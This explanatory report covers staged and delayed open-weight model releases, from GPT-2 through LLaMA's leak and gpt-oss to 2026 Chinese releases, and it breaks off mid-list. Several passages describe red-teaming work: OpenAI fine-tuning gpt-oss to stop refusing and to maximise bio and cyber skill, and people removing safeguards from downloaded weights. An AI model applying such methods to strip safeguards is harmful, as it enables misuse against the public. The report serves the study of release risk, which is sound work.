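# Staged and delayed open-weight releases: how labs trial a model before publishing its weights

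## What does it mean to stage or delay an open-weight release?

In a staged open-weight release, the developer of an AI model first lets a small group or the public use it on the developer's own servers. It publishes the weights later, if at all. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once they are published, anyone can download and run them. In a delayed release, the developer publishes the weights after the model's launch or after the date it first promised. The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai each let some people use a new model before publishing its weights.

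### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, which are called weights and determine how the model turns an input into an answer. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weight files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the company that trained it. The files are ordinary data, though they can be huge. Those of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

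With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through an app, or programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers come back. Anthropic offers its Claude models only this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may well offer hosted access too.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen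 notable open releases and found that none came with the required information about training data. Licences can also disqualify a model, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several that attach conditions to use. Kimi K3's, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million.

People still use the terms loosely. On July 18, 2026, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described Kimi K3 as released and open-source, but nobody outside Moonshot could download it until nine days later. A headline that calls a model "released" may mean only that people can use it in a chat window.

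### Why publication is irreversible

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional". A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot close an open one. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself.)

A developer cannot recall published weights once people have copied them. A platform that hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits such removals with stopping many casual misusers. But anyone who saved the files can keep them and post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot see how people use the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with a case in which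 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use). It could do this because every request passed through its own systems.

Publishing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. A company that hosts a model can correct a flaw for all its users at once, while the developer of a downloaded model can only publish an updated version and hope that people switch. People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards. When Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).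 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because copies cross borders.

The hardware needed to run a model slows its spread somewhat. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that is available from one that is accessible. They calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, needed at least eight data-centre chips, costing about $200,000 before servers. Few individuals can pay that, though renting chips is cheaper and compressed versions run on less hardware. Even if a model is expensive to run, its developer cannot take back the weights after publishing them.

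The basic argument for staging is that publishing weights can't be undone, so a developer that waits keeps the choice of whether to publish. How long a developer should wait depends partly on the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

### The ladder of access

Much of the vocabulary for the steps between secrecy and publication comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, looked at generative models announced between 2018 and 2022 and objected to sorting them into open and closed. She proposed six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. At the more open levels, outsiders can audit and study a model more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over the risks.

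Staged release is an odd fit among the six levels because it is a movement through the others. Solaiman herself notes that GPT-2 started out as staged but would now count as downloadable. Later writers have made the movement explicit. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a US company that publishes open-weight models, describes a release that starts with hosted access for a limited group, widens to monitored access for everyone and may eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning in between. Combining her levels with the company's stages gives a ladder of six steps.

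| Step | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Selected testers | Who the testers are and, on its own servers, what they do | The model, its safeguards and the terms of the test | Any tester's access |
| Public hosted access | Requests and answers from all accounts | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
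| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus users' training data | The same, plus limits on what users may train | Accounts and the versions users have made |
| Gated weights | Who received the files | Future versions only | Approval of new applicants |
| Public weights | Download counts and whatever others post publicly | Future versions only | Its own download page |

The developer's control in the upper rows depends on the weights staying secret. Someone who stole the weights of a model in internal use would have the same files a public release provides, possibly before anyone had tested the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025.

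Selected testers usually work on the developer's servers or in another controlled setting. Z.ai first gave security companies access to GLM-5.3 this way. Solaiman points out that such access is less secure than it looks, because a tester can share a screen or password with someone the developer never approved.

Public hosted access brings in far more people, who use the model in ways no tester thought of. The developer can limit how many requests each user sends and ban those who abuse the service. The developer sees each request and answer but not what the user does next, so Tse and colleagues describe a hosting company's knowledge of downstream use as narrow. Solaiman counts apps and APIs as separate levels because an API gives outside researchers more to work with while the developer can still track them.

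Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular task by training it further on one's own examples. When the developer hosts this service, customers can use the altered model but don't receive its weights. Thinking Machines argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that customers can do more harm this way than with ordinary hosted access, but says the developer can still monitor them, keep its safeguards in place and cut them off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this step because it sells such a service, called Tinker. Still, the developer does keep these controls, because it has not released the weights.

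In a gated release, the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves. This is the first step at which the weights leave the developer's computers, and it can't be undone. Afterwards the developer knows who received the files and may have a signed licence, but it can't see what happens on the applicants' computers. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism because researchers pass files to colleagues, though she grants that it raises a barrier. Weights can also leak before a developer decides to release them widely. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

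Once the weights are public, the developer has only indirect evidence of how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly posted modified versions and sharing incident reports across the industry, but they admit that neither would give the developer complete information. The licence still formally applies, but Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these licences.

Developers don't have to go through every stage or publish the weights at the end. Thinking Machines states that its stages are not a fixed sequence that automatically ends in publication. Anthropic has offered Claude only as a hosted model, without publishing its weights. Other developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model, with no earlier public stage.

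### Five patterns

The cases since 2019 fall into five patterns, which differ in what the developer holds back and from whom.

- Smaller versions first: OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Approved applicants first: Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, in February 2023, to researchers who applied for them.
- Hosted trial first: Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27.
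- Launch postponed for tests: OpenAI put off its open-weight model gpt-oss in mid-2025, citing safety, and published it that August.
- Weights promised but not delivered: Elon Musk said in August 2025 that his company xAI would open its Grok 3 model in about six months, and the date passed without a release.

A single release can follow more than one pattern. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave selected partners access, held the weights back for further tests, and opened its API before publishing them. What a developer can learn also depends on the pattern. It can watch real users during a hosted trial, but if it postpones the launch altogether, it has only its own tests and those of invited outsiders. With the small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI could see how people used a weaker model, but it had to guess from that about the stronger one.

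The last pattern differs from the others because it describes an outcome. Nobody can tell on the day of the promise whether a model will fit it, and a model stops fitting it as soon as the weights are published. Mozilla's September 2026 ranking of leading models labeled such models "Weights promised, not shipped", alongside its labels for open and closed models.

### How to measure a delay

There are two sensible ways to count. One runs from the day the public could first use the model to the day anyone could download the weights. The other runs from the first date the developer promised for the weights to the day they appeared. Write U for first public use, P for the first promised date and W for the day the weights became downloadable. Then:

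W − U = (P − U) + (W − P)

The left side is the total wait after launch. On the right, P − U is the wait the developer planned, and W − P is how far it missed its planned date.

Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after the model launched, with no delay against the promised date. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the launch on July 16. Shortly before the weights were released, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) displayed a countdown to July 27, and Willison confirmed that they arrived that day. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* dates the launch to July 17, which would make the wait ten days.

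The result is reversed for gpt-oss. The public had no access to the model before OpenAI published the weights, so there was no gap between launch and download. But OpenAI released the model later than it had planned, and anyone who looked only at that gap would count it as an immediate release and miss the postponement.

Grok 3's weights were withheld at launch and then missed their promised release date. xAI launched the model in February 2025. That August, Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, reported Musk's pledge to release it, which implied a date around February 2026. Musk repeated the commitment that February, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). The weights were still unavailable in late July, though the only evidence for this is a summary of a Reddit discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's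 missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. On those dates, about seventeen months had passed since launch, five of them after the promised date. The overrun is counted from the first promise because, if each new promise moved the deadline, a developer could postpone a release indefinitely without being counted as late.

GLM-5.3 fits neither measure well. Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026 that it would hold the weights for two weeks, and it published them as promised after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Only chosen partners could use the model at first, so the public had it for less than two weeks before the weights came out. Axios still called the wait a delay, which is reasonable because Z.ai would otherwise have published the weights sooner. For a case like this, the announcement date is the better starting point for measuring the delay.

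Some models have neither a public access date nor a promised release date from which to measure a delay. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while it was still in training (Willison, 2025). Meta opened no public access to the model and, according to Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), never publicly committed to a release date. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta dropped the model before releasing it. A table of average delays would leave Behemoth out, making open-weight developers look more punctual than they are.

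## How did staged release begin, and what did the first trials show?

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given a few opening lines, it could continue the text for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and few people had seen a computer write that well.

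OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety.

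In February OpenAI had no plan to publish the larger versions. It called this decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model from the paper, but argued that holding back the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second size and said it would share the two largest privately with partners in AI and security research.

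### Four sizes in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it | Main reason for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text | To give researchers something to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector | Many groups could already train a similar model |
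| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a model-sharing agreement | No malicious use found, and several useful applications |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% | A stronger detector, a description of the model's biases | Text only slightly more credible than the previous size |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.)

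OpenAI wanted each stage to give people time to study the models and to see the effects of one release before the next. It said that for the May decision it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others might publish something similar, and the demand for beneficial uses. It also considered evidence of real use and experts' guesses about uses it couldn't observe.

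By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily GPT-2's text fooled readers. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. The partners could study the full-size model while the public had only the smaller ones, so OpenAI could learn about it before deciding whether to publish it.

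### What the partners and OpenAI found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell ran the best-known experiment, in which readers judged news-style articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI reported these figures in August and noted that a person had generated the samples and picked some of them to show. The experiment therefore imitated a propaganda operation with human staff and provides less evidence of what the model could do unattended.

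Cornell later compared the model sizes. Readers scored the text for credibility out of 10, and OpenAI published the averages in November:

- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million: 6.72
- 1.5 billion: 6.91

Each step roughly doubled the size of the model. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, and OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. Measured from the 355-million-parameter version, though, the full model's gain was 0.84, more than four times as large. OpenAI used the smaller figure because it had already published the version in between. A developer that releases a model in enough small steps can always find that the next step adds little. The scores also measured only how believable the text was, not how cheaply a spammer could produce it, which was one of OpenAI's original worries.

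OpenAI ran its own detection test by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the generated text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Most text online was human-written, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. If one post in 100 were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds of text, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%.

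Text from larger models was harder to detect, but detectors trained on that text were more accurate and robust. OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish the full model, since anyone could then generate text to train detectors on. It conceded that publishing its own detector would also help people evade it.

The Middlebury researchers tested GPT-2's potential for misuse directly by fine-tuning it on the writing of four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism). The fine-tuned model could produce propaganda for each. Automated detectors did poorly on this text, though their results could still give experts reasonable grounds for suspicion.

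OpenAI found little evidence of misuse outside the laboratory. In August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), it had seen no attempts at malicious use, but had seen people build tools for completing code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions. In November OpenAI said it had no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. This is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the downloaded models and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

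### Could a finding have stopped the next stage?

In August 2019 OpenAI said it planned to publish the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that. It didn't say what kind of finding would be enough, or how bad the misuse would have to be.

OpenAI continued releasing GPT-2 despite several unfavourable results. It said the Cornell survey and similar research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same post in which it released the 774-million-parameter version. By November it knew that extremists could adapt the model for propaganda and that its detector fell well short of its own standard, but it still published the full model. One of its stated reasons was to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, which would have applied whatever the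 partners found. Other groups had also released larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back would have offered less protection than it had in February.

Clear evidence of a spam or propaganda campaign run with GPT-2 might have led OpenAI to stop the release. But OpenAI had no good way to detect such a campaign, and stopping would have withheld only the model sizes it had not yet published.

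In 2019 OpenAI made its own agreements with partners and reached its own decisions. A Stanford-led survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), later warned that outsiders who depend on a developer for early access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

### Hype, openness and OpenAI's reply

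The strongest criticism came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, within weeks of the announcement. It pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no academics, try the full model. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and independent researchers had no way to check them. The EFF said OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points about the risks.

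The EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, then publishes it. With GPT-2, no software maker could fix the problem of convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The EFF expected the danger to grow during the wait, as powerful institutions built their own versions while the public knew little about them.

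Zhang's essay in The Gradient made a broader case for openness. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against a bomb, but that fake photographs lose much of their power once people know how easy they are to make, so publishing GPT-2 would help protect people from it. He also feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy and damage a research culture in which scientists build directly on each other's code. Still, he allowed that a short delay might make sense for some deceptive technologies, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a specific date. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the assumption that access to AI is always good.

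I find the objection about the missing date the most convincing of these, and OpenAI partly met it.

In May, OpenAI announced the sequence of its staged release, and in August it added a rough timetable. It also replied, more broadly, that AI researchers needed practice making such decisions. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed.

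Outside opinion on the staged release remained divided. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group whose members included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little in this case, because others could easily copy the work, but had set a useful precedent. Some developers followed that precedent. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of Grover, their text generator, and Hugging Face decided in May not to publish a large GPT-2 model. Even so, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

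Clark later became more cautious about part of the argument, and warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He still supported the recommendation from the GPT-2 release that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI.

### Students catch up

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, estimated that someone could copy the full model by renting 80 graphics chips for a month. This would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error.

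Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 using free computing time from a Google research programme, about 200 hours of his own work and €600 to €800. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish his model on July 1, 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided against it after talking to people who disagreed. With OpenAI's help, he also found that his copy was much worse than the original. He reported in *Addendum* that on one standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He thought the faults would be easy to fix.

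*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, describes another attempt, in which two master's students with no experience of language modelling successfully rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. They adapted Grover's code, collected web pages by following OpenAI's description, and trained the model on computers that Google provided, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They published the weights for anyone to download.

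OpenAI had written in August that nobody had publicly released a model of this size, and took that as a sign that labs could coordinate. The Brown model came out before the end of that month, more than two months before OpenAI published its own.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that a delay offered little protection because so many people could do what they had done. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting generated text, so withholding them made detection harder. OpenAI had eased the second problem by publishing about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, including samples from the largest version, so researchers could train a detector without having the model.

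A developer's delay keeps a capability from the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent, which for GPT-2 took a little over six months. OpenAI's partners did useful work in that time, and Leahy's decision shows that a public argument can persuade someone to hold back a model. But a single capable group that disagrees can publish one anyway. After the Brown model came out, OpenAI's partners could still learn about the full GPT-2, though their results could no longer keep a model of that kind from the public.

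Timing is harder still because good research on social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to Solaiman. A lab whose competitors are six months behind may get its results too late for them to matter. Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. In May 2024, Willison noted that a programmer could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

### LLaMA and its leak

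On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Instead of publishing the sizes one by one, it offered all four at once to applicants it approved case by case. Academics, industry researchers and people in government or civil society could apply. The licence prohibited commercial use. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", while access to the models would let researchers study problems such as bias and false statements.

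Meta's access restrictions lasted a week. On Friday, March 3, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of the files from each other, with no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone asked Meta to add the link to its own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

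A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company's strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also appeared to be sending copyright requests to have copies taken down, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. GitHub removed at least one copy, but the torrent was already circulating.

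After the leak, the restrictions mainly affected people who chose to follow them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. A Stanford group had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, producing Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the group held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, even though anyone could find the original LLaMA online.

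On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior members of a U.S. Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and had done little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and why it had not used an API or let researchers run the model in a restricted environment on its own systems.

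### Why a gate around files fails differently

The senators' last question is the important one, because the two kinds of gate break in different ways. Once a developer has handed out the files, the secret is only as safe as the least careful recipient. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on the files, independently of the others. With four recipients, the chance of a leak is about 0.4%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%:

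Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that any one recipient leaks and n is the number of recipients. The figures for p are invented, but they show why OpenAI could share the full GPT-2 with a few partners while Meta had much less chance of keeping LLaMA contained. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. It could have reduced p by being stricter and n by approving fewer people, but the release was meant to reach many researchers.

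When a developer keeps a model on its own server, access controls usually fail in limited ways. Someone with a borrowed password can query the model but can't copy it, and the developer can close the account. Theft of the weights from the server would be as irreversible as a leak by torrent, but the developer has only one set of systems to defend and doesn't have to rely on thousands of outsiders to be careful.

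OpenAI had already moved to this arrangement. When it launched its API in 2020, it said it was hard to predict how people would use its models, so it felt safer to widen access gradually through a service than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). This arrangement limits researchers, however. Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that having the full model allows kinds of testing that closed systems do not, which was Meta's reason for sharing the files.

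Meta, by contrast, reaffirmed its commitment to open science after the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. In the announcement, Meta did not mention the leak and argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers could test the models and find problems quickly. Meta also did more safety work before publication this time. Its staff and outside contractors tried to provoke harmful answers from the conversational versions, and Meta used similar prompts to train those models further, though users could still remove the resulting safeguards.

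OpenAI published no further open-weight language models until gpt-oss in 2025. In 2026, Moonshot let the public try Kimi K3 on a server before releasing all the weight files together.

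## Why did OpenAI postpone gpt-oss, and what did it do with the time?

On March 31, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice, then published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what an attacker might do with the weights.

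### Two postponements, two reasons

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI announced | Expected release | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | An open-weight model | No date | |
| June | First postponement | Later in the summer, instead of by the end of June | An unexpected research result |
| July 11 | Second postponement | No date, instead of the following week | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas |
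| August 5 | Release of both models | | |

OpenAI planned special safety tests from the start. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for measuring dangerous capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he promised "extra work" because people would modify the model after release.

When Altman announced the June postponement, he said the research team had made "unexpected and quite amazing" progress and that the result would be "very worth the wait", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. He did not mention safety in the announcement.

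In July, Altman wrote that OpenAI was delaying gpt-oss because it needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. He added in the post, which Gizmodo reproduced, that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". He said the situation was new for OpenAI, whose only earlier open-weight language model, GPT-2, was far weaker.

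Aidan Clark, the vice-president who ran the open-model team, gave a broader reason for the delay, saying the team already thought the model's capabilities were "phenomenal" but wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", Samaa TV reported. Clark also said "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

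Moonshot launched Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the same day as the July postponement. A strong rival might have given OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own model, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

OpenAI released the models 36 days after its end-of-June target. The June postponement accounts for roughly two weeks of that delay and the July one for roughly three.

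### Testing the model an attacker could make

OpenAI had described the idea behind its main safety test more than a year earlier. In a March 2024 comment to a US government agency studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) argued that developers should test how a malicious person could modify a model, including by fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Those refusal rates apply to the model as published, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

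In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which they called malicious fine-tuning, to gpt-oss-120b. They imagined a technically skilled attacker who could gather specialist training data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The OpenAI team simulated this attacker using the company's own best training methods.

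OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. It also trained a biology version, using a web browser and expert material, and a cybersecurity version, using "capture the flag" contests, in which entrants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

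The Preparedness Framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. The team did no extra training for this ability because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the danger level and unlikely to get much closer through fine-tuning.

The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would be dangerous in absolute terms, and whether publishing it would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from existing open-weight models.

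### What counts as "High"

OpenAI judged absolute risk against the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, it would meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, beyond the help already available.

OpenAI had loosened its rules for this level two weeks after announcing the open model. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

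The first allowance should matter little for open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. A High rating should therefore have stopped the release of gpt-oss, although OpenAI never explicitly said it would have. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was right to combine an absolute limit with a comparison to existing models, provided that OpenAI really would have withheld the model if the answers had been different.

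The researchers gave the model harmless or mostly harmless tests of skills related to causing harm, and compared its scores with those of human experts and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High in both domains. They did not directly measure whether novices could do more harm with the model's help. OpenAI tested a version of o3 that would not refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

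### What the tests found

| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' consensus answer | Below | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% (median expert 42%) | Below both | Lower |
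| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Lower |
| Professional-level hacking contests | None | | Three points lower |
| Five simulated computer networks | None | | Both 0% without help |

The altered model did best on written knowledge and worst on practical laboratory problems. It beat o3 by one point on one knowledge test, but OpenAI's separate *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead on that test. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warned that their figures weren't exactly comparable with the card's.

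SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. OpenAI later added two more Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss, but on TroubleshootingBench both the original and the altered gpt-oss were clearly better than all three open models. This exception is awkward because the test covers hands-on skills that OpenAI considered a bottleneck for novices.

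OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes the conclusion somewhat more believable.

One safeguard, filtering the training data, made no measurable difference to gpt-oss's performance on biology. Before training, OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material and roughly halved some of the other biology data, but gpt-oss performed similarly to o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

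Specialist training in cybersecurity barely helped. The altered model's gain on professional-level contests was small enough to be due to chance. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much repeated attempts would help, the researchers fitted this curve to the contest results:

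Share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and the formula would match the one for leaks from LLaMA's approved applicants. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for someone searching software for flaws in private, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

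OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that these findings informed its decision to publish.

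### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI invited three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data, and an hour to question the researchers. The results they saw came from o4-mini, after OpenAI had applied the same method to it.

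OpenAI kept the review narrow. According to METR (2025), suggestions had to be for additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and they had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Among the changes, it:

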